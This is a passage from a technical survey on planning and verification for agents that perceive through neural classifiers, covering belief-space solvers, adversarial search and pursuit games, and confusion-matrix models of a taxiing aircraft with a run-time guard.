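| | 5 points | 547,753 | 1,337 |
| | 1 region | 550,685 | 2,075 |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 4 points | 154,009 | 228 |
| | 6 points | 868,257 | 1,467 |
| | 1 region | 22,919 | 995 |
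| Aircraft, 15 actions | 4 points | 32,387 | 184 |
| | 6 points | 19,218 | 127 |
| | 1 region | 21,102 | 2,419 |

Every run took less than an hour on one server processor. Starting from a belief with more points did not always take more work. The run with over 1.4 million regions started from three points and needed 174 rounds of search, while the run from five points needed 119. Each round adds functions, and later functions have more pieces.

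A stored strategy of this size is also slow to use. With 1.4 million regions, loading the functions, looking up the best actions and updating the beliefs took 339 seconds. The solver took longer when Yan and colleagues raised the discount factor, because later rewards then counted for more and the search had to go deeper.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

The second case study is the aircraft collision-avoidance system, which has nine networks, each with one hidden layer of 16 units. The environment state consists of the networks' three inputs, including the relative altitude, which ranges up to 2000 feet either way, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, which ranges up to 20 seconds. The previous advisory determines which network the system uses, so the perception function depends on the agent's memory.

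This memory also includes the pilot's level of trust. Following an advisory raises trust by one level, and departing from it lowers trust with probability one half. Nine previous advisories, four trust levels and nine current advisories give 324 agent states. The exact method would raise the number of functions to the 324th power at each step.

The other aircraft climbs at a constant rate. On paths that would have led to a conflict, the planner changed course and its aircraft narrowly escaped. Every strategy Yan and colleagues examined had the aircraft descend to avoid the conflict.

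With all 15 accelerations available, the planner chose one that the advisory suggested in at most a third of cases, and never in two of the four settings. Average trust stayed between 1.0 and 1.3. Yan and colleagues attribute the low compliance to the large number of equally good strategies, many of which descend faster than advised at first and more gently later. The reward does not favour compliance, so the planner uses an advisory as evidence of the aircraft's position and need not follow it. A designer who wants pilots to follow the system would have to include compliance in the reward.

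The version with 15 actions has shorter solving times in the table than the version with fewer actions, but the two started from different beliefs. The beliefs for the 15-action version had less time left before the aircraft met, so there were fewer states to explore.

The guarantees are also weaker than in the parking task. Yan and colleagues state an accuracy of 0.1, but in seven of the eight aircraft runs they report a wider gap between the bounds. The widest is 1.24, from a lower bound of −1.24 to an upper bound of 0. The penalty for a conflict is 1000 before discounting. At β = 0.75, the discounted penalty for a conflict ten seconds ahead is at least 56, so a lower bound of −1.24 limits the probability of such a conflict to about 2%. For a conflict twenty seconds ahead, the discounted penalty may be as little as 3.2, and the same bound allows a probability of up to 39%. The discounted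 value alone does not establish safety here, and the safety argument depends on a separate check of the paths.

### Comparison with a finite solver

From a particle belief, the parking car can reach only finitely many positions in a given number of moves. Yan and colleagues used this to compare NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a fast point-based solver for finite POMDPs. For the small square without obstacles, they built one model from all positions reachable in four moves and another from those reachable in six. SARSOP solved these models faster, as one would expect, since it does not have to calculate with polygons.

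They then shifted the starting points, as in the test of regions against particles, and gave each shifted point the value of the nearest point in SARSOP's list. For small shifts, NS-HSVI's lower bounds were at least as high as these values. Its updates assign a value to the whole region around each visited point, while SARSOP's values cover only the points on its list. The list for four moves did notably worse because it left out positions that matter for the reward.

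This is good evidence that regions help when the starting position is slightly wrong, but not that NS-HSVI finds better strategies when the starting points are right. The test covers only the easiest of the parking tasks, and the nearest-point rule is a simple way to extend SARSOP's results.

### What the guarantee depends on

The bounds hold for a model in which the network's output is a known, deterministic function of the state, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge is limiting. A designer can include a random sensor fault by adding it to the environment state as a variable with a few possible values, but this increases the number of dimensions. The method cannot handle images, for the same reasons that prevented an exact partition of the taxiway.

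The solver also needs the perception partition as polytopes. The published examples use small networks. The parking network has two inputs and the aircraft networks have three, with at most 16 hidden units each.

Each action must map regions with flat faces to regions with flat faces. The vertical aircraft model meets this condition, but a related system that advises pilots to turn left or right does not, because turning makes the flat faces curved. Each action must also have finitely many outcomes, so a continuous range of gust strengths has to be replaced with a short list of typical gusts.

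Finally, the rewards must be discounted, because no algorithm can solve the general undiscounted problem, even for POMDPs with finitely many states. Discounting makes the problem manageable by giving distant events little weight, so it suits parking a car better than flying an aircraft, where distant events can matter more.

### Solvers from 2026

Yan and colleagues extended the method to games with a fully informed opponent, and *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) computes strategies for such games during play. POMDP research more broadly has also moved towards planning during operation. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that solvers which compute a full strategy in advance scale poorly to large or continuous spaces. Online solvers plan only from the current belief, usually a set of particles, and replan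 after each step. They need a simulator of the world but do not need to partition it, so the sensor could be a neural network of any size.

Such solvers usually come with weaker guarantees, though this is changing. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) starts from a much simpler problem, for instance one in which the agent ignores all future observations. It estimates upper and lower bounds on the value of each action and makes the problem more detailed as needed. These bounds hold with a stated probability after finite computation, but only for the particle version of the problem, so they do not account for positions that the particles miss.

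*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* argues that expected reward is also a poor way to express safety, because violations may be rare and catastrophic. The parking planner that risked a collision when the penalty was 1000 is a small example. A designer can instead require that the probability of avoiding all bad states exceed a threshold. No algorithm can decide in general whether a strategy that meets this requirement exists. But Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if one exists, then one with finite memory also exists, and a program can check any finite-memory strategy quickly.

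The tool CPLUS alternates between guessing a strategy and checking it. In one example, a robot in a small grid can see only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot has to stay safe with a probability above 0.7. An online planner suggests actions for a few short histories, and CPLUS generalises them to the simplest matching strategy, "always go right". A model checker finds that this strategy takes the robot out of the grid with a probability of about 0.66. CPLUS then queries the planner about the failing path and builds a strategy with four memory states, which goes right three times and then moves back and forth between two safe cells. The model checker confirms a safety probability of 0.729.

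On a corridor task that requires 50 moves to the right, CPLUS found a strategy with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that tries strategies in order of size, found none within ten minutes. PAYNT did much better on random grids, where a single memory state was usually enough. With a threshold of 0.5, it solved 19 of 20 grids in hundredths of a second or less, while CPLUS solved 8. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using several tools side by side. CPLUS slows down when there are many possible observations. It also requires a finite model, so applying it to the parking square would first require a list of reachable positions like the one for SARSOP.

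In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák and Kurečka (2026) train a recurrent neural network to act instead of using an online planner. They then extract a finite-state strategy that imitates the network and that a program can evaluate formally. On problems with large state spaces, their method outperformed the leading POMDP solvers.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) uses no probabilities and requires the agent to stay safe whatever the environment does. In the main example, a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one between heights 0 and 1 and the other between heights 2 and 3. It measures its height only once, using a beacon that always reads either 1 too high or 1 too low. As with the misread strip, the error repeats, so a second reading would not help.

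The robot lines up with a door without ever finding out which error the beacon has. It remembers the reading, adjusts it for its own later moves and steers until the adjusted number lies between 1 and 2. It is then in line with the lower door if the beacon read too high, and with the upper door if the beacon read too low.

Their tool, Verena, finds such strategies automatically. It explores short runs of the game, looks for a few numbers that summarise what the robot needs to remember, and then solves an ordinary game over those numbers. Yan and colleagues' agents choose from a short list of actions, but Verena also handles continuous ones, such as any change of height between −1 and 1. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, ten of which have no safe strategy, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. On a wider set of 45 problems, Verena solved 44, while versions that stored the last two or three observations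 instead of choosing what to remember solved 27.

Verena may never finish on some problems, and it can handle only models written in linear arithmetic. A small ReLU classifier fits this restriction because its regions have flat faces. A designer could therefore, in principle, give Verena the perception partition as its sensor. Pan and colleagues tested noisy, delayed and missing readings, but not a trained network.

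## What changes when other agents act in the same world?

Another agent can choose its position, including one where the classifier is wrong. A planner that models its surroundings as random gives little weight to a misclassified region if agents rarely end up there by chance. An opponent who knows about the region can go there every time.

### A search game on the toy classifier

Suppose an intruder picks a position on the toy line from 0 to 4. The classifier labels positions up to 2.2 as A and those beyond as B, and a seeker receives the label for the intruder's position. The seeker then searches one half of the line, left or right of 2, and wins if the intruder is there. The obvious plan is to search left after A and right after B.

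Against an intruder who picks a position at random, this plan wins 95% of the time, which is the classifier's accuracy. It never wins against an intruder who hides at 2.1, because the classifier labels that position A and the seeker searches left.

The seeker can do better by choosing at random after A. If it searches left with probability t, it catches an intruder in the left half with probability t and one in the misread strip with probability 1 − t. An informed intruder hides where it is less likely to be caught, so the seeker's best choice is t = 1/2, which wins half the time. The intruder can prevent the seeker from winning more often by choosing the left half and the strip with equal probability. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, so these strategies form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is one half.

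A seeker with no classifier can also win half the time by tossing a coin, so 95% accuracy gives the seeker no advantage against this intruder. Moving the classifier's border from 2.2 to 2.02 would raise the accuracy to 99.5%, but the value would remain one half as long as the intruder can find the strip and fit inside it.

Guarding against the informed intruder has a cost when the intruder is in fact random:

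| Chance of searching left after A | Wins against a random intruder | Wins against an informed intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 75% | 83.75% | 25% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 50% |

If a share q of intruders know about the strip, the seeker's overall success rate when t is at least 1/2 is (1 − q)(0.5 + 0.45t) + q(1 − t). This rises with t when q is below 0.45/1.45, or about 31%, so the seeker should then trust the label completely. When q is higher, it falls with t, so the seeker should toss a coin after A.

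The intruder must also be precise. If it aims for 2.1 but may end up anywhere within 0.2 of that, it lands in the strip only half the time, and a trusting seeker catches it the other half.

If the seeker's left search extends to 2.2, searching left is correct for every position labelled A, and the seeker always wins. As with the shared labels "near" and "far", a label is good enough when one action works for every state it covers. Adding a second classifier with its border at 1.9 instead would not help against a precise intruder, because positions between 1.9 and 2.2 would all produce the same pair of labels, and some of them lie on each side of 2.

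### Two cars that choose at the same time

In 2022 Yan and colleagues defined a model for agents like these, the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game. "Concurrent" means the agents choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent has its own memory, actions and perception function, like the single agent in a neuro-symbolic POMDP, and they all share one continuous environment. The steps of a move follow the same order as in the POMDP, but a percept may now depend on the memory of every agent.

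In one example, a red car and a blue car play a game in which each perceives a cell label for itself and one for the other car. Red remembers which of the two spots it prefers, and changes this preference with probability 0.5 when blue appears to be closer to that spot and both cars are driving towards it. Blue has no memory.

Red earns 1000 for each step when it appears to be in its preferred spot, or 500 if blue appears to be there too. If the two appear to share any other cell, red loses 1000. Blue's reward is the negative of red's, which makes the game zero-sum. With more than two agents, the model can divide them into two coalitions with opposed aims.

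### Computing the value of a zero-sum game

If red announces its strategy and blue then picks the best reply, the most that red can secure is the game's lower value. If blue announces first, the most that red can secure is the upper value. When the two values are equal, neither player is worse off for announcing first, and the common number is the value of the game from that starting state.

The value satisfies an equation that looks one step ahead. For a state s, let V(s′) be the current estimate for each possible next state, and let

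Q(s, a₁, a₂) = r(s, a₁, a₂) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) V(s′)

be the worth of the pair of actions a₁ and a₂. The minimax backup replaces V(s) with

max over u₁, min over u₂, of Σ u₁(a₁) u₂(a₂) Q(s, a₁, a₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the probabilities with which the two cars choose their actions. Suppose red can go up or right and blue can block either way. Say a crash is worth −600 to red, an escape upwards 900 and an escape to the right 600. If red always took the same way, blue would block it. If red goes up with probability 4/9 and right with probability 5/9, it expects about 67 whatever blue does, and this is the state's new value. A program finds these probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

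Yan and colleagues prove that the value exists, and that repeated backups converge to it, if the model meets three conditions. First, the states must divide into finitely many regions, with each agent's percept and the rewards constant within each region. Second, for any joint action, any division of the next states into finitely many regions must correspond to a division of the present states into finitely many regions. Third, the images and preimages of measurable sets under the environment's moves must be measurable. The third condition ensures that the value exists. The first two ensure that every estimate on the way to it is also constant within each of finitely many regions, so a computer can store it.

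As in the single-car solver, the program splits regions until one state can represent each, so it needs to solve only one small game per region in every round. In the parking game, it splits the cells into quarters because a move covers only half a cell. It doesn't need to split the quarters again because each move carries a whole quarter onto another.

This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for each spot that red may prefer, or 8,192 in all. The program took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, roughly a hundredth of a second for each small game. Each round multiplies the error by at most 0.6, the discount factor. Since the value lies between -2500 and 2500, 46 rounds bring the error below a millionth, apart from rounding.

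Some of the resulting moves look odd. In one area near the top of the square, red cannot avoid a crash, so it drives left to delay the crash, because a loss of 1000 counts as only 600 if it comes one step later. From another area, it drives right to bring about the conditions under which it may change its preferred spot.

The experiment used the classifier whose borders follow the grid exactly instead of the trained network. It therefore shows that the method runs, but not how a network's errors affect the game.

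### Strategies that use more than the percepts

Each car has a perception function that returns only labels, but the strategies in this model may depend on the full state, including the exact coordinates of both cars. The labels still determine when a car may park, when red changes its preference and how much reward it earns. A misread label therefore changes the rules of the game, but the players still know the full state.

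In the search game, this assumption would let the seeker choose a half knowing the intruder's exact position. The seeker would always win, whereas a seeker who receives only the label wins half the time. The parking strategy has a similar problem, because it can prescribe different actions for the four quarters of a cell, and a car that receives only the cell's label couldn't carry them out.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They explain that extending the definition to hidden states is straightforward, but it makes the computation much harder, and no general algorithms existed for computing values and strategies in games with hidden states. They also argue that the fully observed game can be a step towards the harder one, because an agent's belief about a hidden state can be treated as a known state.

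These are good reasons to start by assuming full information, but the assumption limits what the computed value means. Extra information can't hurt a player who may ignore it, so the computed value is an upper limit on what the red car can achieve if it sees only labels while blue still sees everything. If blue also sees only labels, the true value may be higher or lower. The assumption fits best if the cars get their exact positions from another source, but then they would hardly need the classifier.

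### Agents whose aims are not opposed

Treating blue as an enemy is a cautious way to model a driver who only wants to park. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each agent its own reward and looks for equilibria over a fixed number of steps. It also assumes full observation.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and none gains by disobeying. Yan and colleagues require an equilibrium of either kind to hold in every situation the game may reach, including those that follow a mistake. Many equilibria may meet this requirement, so they look for one with the highest social welfare, which is the sum of the agents' rewards.

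The usual method, backward induction, solves the last step first, then works backward, picking the best equilibrium in each situation. The result can provably be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose car 1 can take a main road, with a payoff of 1 for car 1 and 100 for car 2, or turn into a narrow lane where the cars meet. In the lane, each car gets 2 if both keep right. If both keep left, car 1 gets 0 and car 2 gets 3. If they choose different sides, each loses 1.

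In the lane, keeping right and keeping left are both equilibria, and backward induction selects keeping right because the cars' payoffs sum to 4 instead of 3. Car 1 then prefers the lane, where it gets 2, to the main road, where it gets 1. If the cars had settled on keeping left in the lane, car 1 would have stayed on the main road, and the total would have been 101 instead of 4.

Yan and colleagues can find the best equilibrium exactly with one large nonlinear program, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their approximate method, frozen subgame improvement, starts from any equilibrium and picks one path through the game. It optimises the choices along that path while holding all others fixed, then repeats this with another path. The result remains an equilibrium, and its total reward never falls. The program evaluates the classifiers only at states reachable from the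 given start, so the classifiers can be any kind of network.

The method was tested on two cars and two parking spots in a grid of 5 by 4 cells, with percepts that identify each position exactly. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and car 2 earned a bonus of 5.5 for visiting a certain cell. Over eight steps, frozen subgame improvement found a Nash equilibrium with a total of −4.5, while backward induction found a worse one that ignored the bonus. With correlated strategies, both methods reached −1.5. When the game lasted only six steps, backward induction sent car 2 to the bonus cell and left it no time to park, for a total of −2.5. The improved strategy parked both cars for a higher total.

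A second case study uses the aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a network and a pilot in each of two aircraft. Equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation in fewer steps than expected from the zero-sum analysis, because the other pilot also wants to avoid a collision. This gain depends on the other agent having the aims the designer assumed. A worst-case strategy doesn't need this assumption, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

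### A fully informed opponent

Hidden states make a game harder because each agent must consider what the other believes. If the seeker and the intruder both had limited sight, the seeker's best search would depend on where the intruder expected it to look, which would depend on what the intruder thought the seeker believed, and so on without end.

Yan and colleagues avoid this regress in their 2023 game by limiting only one player's sight. The first agent perceives the environment through a neural classifier, and the second agent knows everything, including the first agent's percept and memory. The second agent can therefore work out the first agent's belief, and the first doesn't need to guess what the second believes about the state, because the second knows the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the finite version of this game, in which the partially observing player bases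 its choices on its own past actions and observations, while its opponent may use all past states, actions and observations.

The first agent still has to assume something about its opponent's behaviour to update its belief. After the label A, the chance that the intruder is in the strip is 9% for a random intruder and 50% for the informed intruder in equilibrium. The classifier and the label are the same, but Bayes' rule gives different answers because the intruders choose their positions differently.

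Yan and colleagues adapted their single-agent solver to this game. The new version has to solve a small game at a belief instead of just picking the best action, and the opponent in that small game may choose a different action for every hidden state. The theory is less complete than for the fully observed game. With infinitely many states the value may not exist, and Yan and colleagues restrict their results to games where it does.

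Storing a complete strategy for such a game takes a lot of memory, so *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) computes each action during play, adapting an idea from the poker program DeepStack. DeepStack has to estimate at every stage what its opponent could still win. The 2024 method uses value bounds computed in advance, so each agent solves only one linear program per step. Both agents' strategies come within a chosen accuracy of the game's value, measured from the starting belief.

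To keep the true state in its belief, the partially informed agent updates as if its opponent chose every action with equal probability, so it never rules out a position the opponent could have reached. This leaves many possible states in the belief, which makes the linear programs larger.

The informed agent keeps an estimate of the first agent's belief. It updates this estimate using its own planned actions, so the estimate drifts away from the actual belief. In one simulated game, the first agent's belief contained a position that the estimate had dropped. The initial guarantee still holds, but the informed agent can't take full advantage of later mistakes.

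### The misled pursuer

In the pursuit game on a 3 by 3 grid, the pursuer receives only the label of its own cell, while the evader knows both positions and what the pursuer perceives. The pursuer earns 100 whenever both are actually in the same cell. The pursuer can move in eight directions and the evader in four.

With the more precise of the two trained networks and a discount factor of 0.7, two hours of computing bounded the value between 5.28 and 6.63. A certain capture eight steps ahead would be worth about 5.8, so even a pursuer with a good network does poorly against an evader who knows everything. Adding a second pursuer raised the lower bound to 14.1, but the upper bound was still as high as 39.9 because the 64 joint actions slowed the search.

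The coarse network also limited where the pursuer could move. A pursuer that perceives itself in a cell at the edge of the square may not choose moves that would take it out of the square. In cell A, for instance, it may not move left or down, so a pursuer that is really next to A but perceives itself in A cannot step into it. In the simulated games, the evader moved to cell A or cell I, which the pursuer's strategy never visited, and stayed there. The pursuer failed to catch it even when it perceived itself in a cell that almost coincided with the area where it believed the evader to be.

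Yan and colleagues conclude that the coarse network performs considerably worse than the precise one. The simulations support this, but the published bounds don't show how large the difference is, because the runs used different discount factors. The coarse network's run used a factor of 0.99 and gave a value between 34.97 and 35.97, whereas the precise network's runs used factors between 0.7 and 0.9. A factor closer to 1 makes the same captures worth more. The coarse run was the only one to finish before its time limit, taking three minutes, because the pursuer could reach fewer regions.

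The evader in this model knows the network exactly. Few real opponents would, but one without access to the weights might still find the corners the pursuer never visits by watching it many times.

### The vehicle and the pedestrian

In the other experiment, a vehicle approaches a crossing and perceives the pedestrian only through the three labels of its intention classifier. It knows its own speed, which is between 0 and 30 kilometres per hour. At each step it can brake or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, or hold its speed. The pedestrian moves at 4.5 metres per second and chooses at each step whether to cross or go back.

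Yan and colleagues model the pedestrian as the opponent in a zero-sum game, so the pedestrian tries to be hit. They use this as a worst case, because a strategy that is safe against this pedestrian is safe against any behaviour the model allows. In the simulations, they made the pedestrian cross.

In many of the simulated cases the vehicle could cross safely because the label changed early enough for it to slow down. From another starting point the label changed much later, and Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe.

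The braking distances explain why a late label matters. At 24 kilometres per hour, the vehicle needs 7.4 metres to stop. A pedestrian who starts 10 metres ahead reaches the crash zone when the vehicle has covered 7.5 metres, if the pedestrian is in its path by then. Waiting one 0.3-second step at constant speed for a clearer label uses up 2 of those metres, so the vehicle can no longer stop in time. At 30 kilometres per hour, it needs 11.6 metres and can't stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

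The solver ran out of time, so its failure to find a safe strategy doesn't prove that none exists. The published bounds match a reward of 200 for each step without a crash, which gives a maximum of 666.67 at a discount factor of 0.7. From one starting point, the solver guaranteed 620.54 after two hours. That is 46 below the maximum, and a single step in the crash zone five steps ahead would lower the total by only about 34, so the guarantee doesn't rule one out. With two possible starting points, the guarantee was 526.34, which is too low to rule out a crash at the next step. Yan and colleagues chose these starting points so that a crash should be avoidable. Running the solver with exact positions instead of the labels would help separate the effect of the network from that of the time limit.

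### Newer pursuit games

Recent methods for pursuit with limited sight mostly learn something other than the label of a state. *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues, 2025) trains two drones to pursue an evader in a city where buildings block the view. Before the chase, reinforcement learning produces a series of increasingly sophisticated evaders and trains pursuers against them. During the chase, a classifier guesses which of these evaders the drones are facing, and the drones play the best response to it.

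The label here describes the opponent's strategy, and a mistake in it can do as much harm as a mistake about position. In the search game, the best response to a random intruder is to trust the label, but this never catches an intruder who hides in the strip. An opponent could therefore gain by behaving like a simpler one until the classifier settles on the wrong guess. A team would limit this loss by playing a mixture of the best response and the equilibrium strategy, and the table shows what it gives up by doing so in the search game.

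Other methods keep a set of possible states without guessing how the opponent chooses among them. *R2PS* (2025) starts with a pursuit strategy that is optimal when everyone sees everything. When the evader is out of range, the pursuers track every position it could have reached and apply an extended version of the strategy to that set. The proof that the extension is optimal covers only an unlimited observation range. The method also treats detection inside the range as exact, so a pursuer that misreads a position could drop the true one from the set.

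The robot with the biased beacon, from Pan and colleagues, shows how much detail such a set must preserve. When its adjusted reading is 1.5, its height is either 0.5 or 2.5. The whole range between these heights is still a sound description because it includes the true height, but it also includes the stretch of wall between the doors, so the proof of safety fails. Similarly, when a classifier can misread, an unnecessarily large set of possible positions can leave an agent with no action that is safe for all of them.

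## How are a classifier's mistakes measured and built into the decision model?

The planners and games in the last two sections contain the network's exact decision boundaries. Nobody can compute these for a network that reads camera images, so designers instead count the network's mistakes on test images and put the error rates into the decision model.

### From counts to probabilities

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry is the number of test inputs of that class that received that label. Suppose a tester draws 500 positions on the toy line from the zone below 2 and 500 from outside it. The classifier, whose border is at 2.2, gives the label A to all 500 positions in the zone and to about 50 of those outside it. The other 450 or so get the label B. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each label in each true state,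 so A has probability 1 in the zone and about 0.1 outside it.

A textbook POMDP needs these observation probabilities. If the agent is equally likely to be inside or outside the zone beforehand and receives A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 9%, that it is outside. The exact border gave the same figure. The two models differ from the second look, because the matrix makes another A unlikely outside the zone, while the actual classifier repeats its label at the same position.

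For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues had 11,108 test pictures from Boeing. They sorted TaxiNet's estimates into five position classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three heading classes. The heading matrix is:

| True heading | Labelled "aligned" | Labelled "left" | Labelled "right" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
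| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Overall, 70% of the heading labels and 62% of the position labels were correct.

Dividing by rows matters because the row shares do not depend on how many pictures of each class the test set contains, provided that the pictures of each class are typical of what the camera sees in that state. By contrast, of the 4,360 pictures labelled "left", only 46% show an aircraft that points left, and most of the others show an aligned one. That 46% would rise if the test set contained fewer pictures of aligned aircraft. A planner can combine the row shares with its own belief, as in the conversion from class probabilities to evidence.

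The position labels are least reliable where the aircraft most needs correcting. TaxiNet correctly labelled 84% of the pictures taken at the centre but only 25% of those taken at the far left, and it labelled 38% of the far-left pictures "centre". Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance at the centre to training mainly on aircraft that follow the line. The network confused the two sides of the taxiway in only 8 pictures.

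### The taxiing loop as a Markov chain

The perception abstraction is a component that takes the true state and draws a label with the probabilities that the confusion matrix gives for that state. It replaces both the camera and the network. Its size depends only on the number of classes, not on the number of weights in the network, and the analyst doesn't need access to the weights.

The other two components are tables. The controller's table gives an action for each pair of labels: straight on, left or right. The table for the aircraft's movement gives the next true state for each true state and action. Together they determine the probability of moving from state s to state s′:

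P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over all labels y whose action takes the aircraft from s to s′,

where α(s, y) is the probability of label y in state s. The controller is fixed, so there is nothing left to choose, and the model is a Markov chain, a Markov decision process with a single action in every state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that the aircraft reaches a failure state within a given number of steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues check for two failures, leaving the taxiway and turning too far away from the centre line. For simplicity, their model draws the position label and the heading label independently.

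When the aircraft is at the centre, the controller steers against its heading, so the heading label "left" leads to a right turn. When the aircraft is left of the line, the controller turns it right, unless it already points right, in which case it goes straight. The rules for the right-hand side mirror these. An aircraft that starts aligned at the centre and receives only correct labels stays there, so every failure in the calculation below comes from a perception error.

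### Three decisions by hand

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the code of their model, and the first few steps are short enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts aligned at the centre. The table shows the probability of each pair of labels and the action that follows.

| Position label | Heading "aligned" (67.5%) | Heading "left" (30.4%) | Heading "right" (2.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Centre" (84.2%) | straight on, 56.8% | turn right, 25.6% | turn left, 1.8% |
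| "Left" (1.0%) | turn right, 0.7% | turn right, 0.3% | straight on, 0.02% |
| "Right" (14.8%) | turn left, 10.0% | straight on, 4.5% | turn left, 0.3% |

The aircraft goes straight with probability 0.61 and turns needlessly with probability 0.39 (0.27 to the right and 0.12 to the left). In 4.5% of cases, it goes straight only because two wrong labels cancel out.

A right turn takes the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. If it turns right again, the heading exceeds the limit. The controller makes this second right turn almost only when the position label is "centre", which has probability 0.339 here, and the heading label is "left", which has probability 0.107. Together these labels have probability 3.6%, and rarer pairs raise the total to 3.7%. The probability of a heading failure by the second decision is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.98%. Heading failure after a left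 turn is negligible because TaxiNet recognises a left heading reliably.

Nearly all of this risk comes from one entry in the matrix, the 211 pictures of aircraft pointing right that the classifier labeled "left". If it had labeled them "aligned" instead, heading accuracy would still be 70%, but the probability of failure by the second decision would drop to about 0.01%. The closed-loop model reflects this difference because it weights each mistake by what the controller does next, while accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

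Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions, for example a right turn followed by two steps straight on. By the third decision, the probability of leaving is 0.9% and the probability of a heading failure is 1.7%. There are soon too many cases to work through by hand, but PRISM evaluates a query with a horizon of 30 in less than a tenth of a second.

### A guard on the network's output

A run-time guard checks each picture during operation and accepts or rejects the network's output. To build theirs, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 pictures. For each picture, they recorded the values of the 160 neurons in the network's three dense layers and whether the estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. They then used a decision-tree program to look for ranges of neuron values that occur only with bad estimates. One of the resulting rules, which sets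 limits on seven neurons, matched 755 pictures, and TaxiNet's estimates were bad for all of them.

The guard consists of the rules that matched the most pictures. If a picture matches any of them, the system rejects the output and reads the camera again. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts or switches to a fail-safe mode. The check adds little computation because the network already computes the neuron values.

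On the 11,108 test pictures, the guard accepted 9,125, or 82.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues then built new matrices from the accepted pictures alone. Heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and position accuracy from 62% to 66%. The same hand calculation with the new probabilities gives:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Needless turn at the first decision | 39% | 32% |
| Heading failure by the second decision | 0.98% | 0.43% |
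| Heading failure by the third decision | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| Leaving the taxiway by the third decision | 0.91% | 0.40% |

The guard halves the risk although it raises accuracy by only a few points, because it happens to reduce the most harmful mistakes. The probability that an aircraft pointing right gets the label "left" falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. The guard rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong heading labels, and it also rejected 840 correct ones.

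The model uses a single acceptance rate of 82.1% for all states, but the guard accepted 95% of the pictures from aircraft pointing left and 79% of those from aligned aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. The model also assumes that each new picture passes or fails independently of the last. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If fog or a dirty lens caused the first rejection, the next nine are far more likely than the model assumes.

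Other guards act on the controller's choice of action. *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes a set of states at each step and uses it to filter the steering command. In a simulated taxiing task, an attacker who slightly altered the observations drove an unfiltered aircraft out of its safe region, while the filtered one stayed on the runway. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, within the simulation's 0.1-second time step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests a shield based on conformal prediction on a similar simulated aircraft, whose network classifies position and heading directly.

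### How far off the probabilities may be

Every probability in the matrix is an estimate from a finite sample. The 10.7% comes from 211 of 1,972 pictures of aircraft pointing right, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.3% to 12.1%. With only 100 such pictures, the interval would run from about 5% to 17%. Even the narrower range means that the probability of a heading failure by the second decision could be between 0.85% and 1.1%, before counting uncertainty in the other entries.

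Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to allow for all the entries at once. It replaces every estimated probability with a variable and derives a formula for the probability of failure from them. It then computes intervals for the variables from the counts and searches for the highest and lowest values the formula can take within them. These give an interval for the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, between 95% and 99% in their tests. The intervals were narrower for the guarded system.

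This analysis scales badly. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get beyond a horizon of N = 4 within a two-hour limit. In their code that means three moves, and a taxiing aircraft makes far more decisions. The figures for longer horizons are therefore single numbers with no stated margin of error.

The model also assigns zero probability to any mistake that never occurred in the test set. For example, none of the 2,101 pictures of aircraft pointing left received the label "right", but the data are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%. FACT can include entries for such mistakes, but this raised the running time for one query from 6 to 141 seconds and hardly changed the intervals at a horizon of N = 3. Păsăreanu and colleagues left these entries out of their main results, and suggest that a proof about the network could rule some of them out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic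 Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the same problem by building the abstraction from sampled runs of the whole system, with guarantees that it then checks against new runs.

### A matrix for each condition

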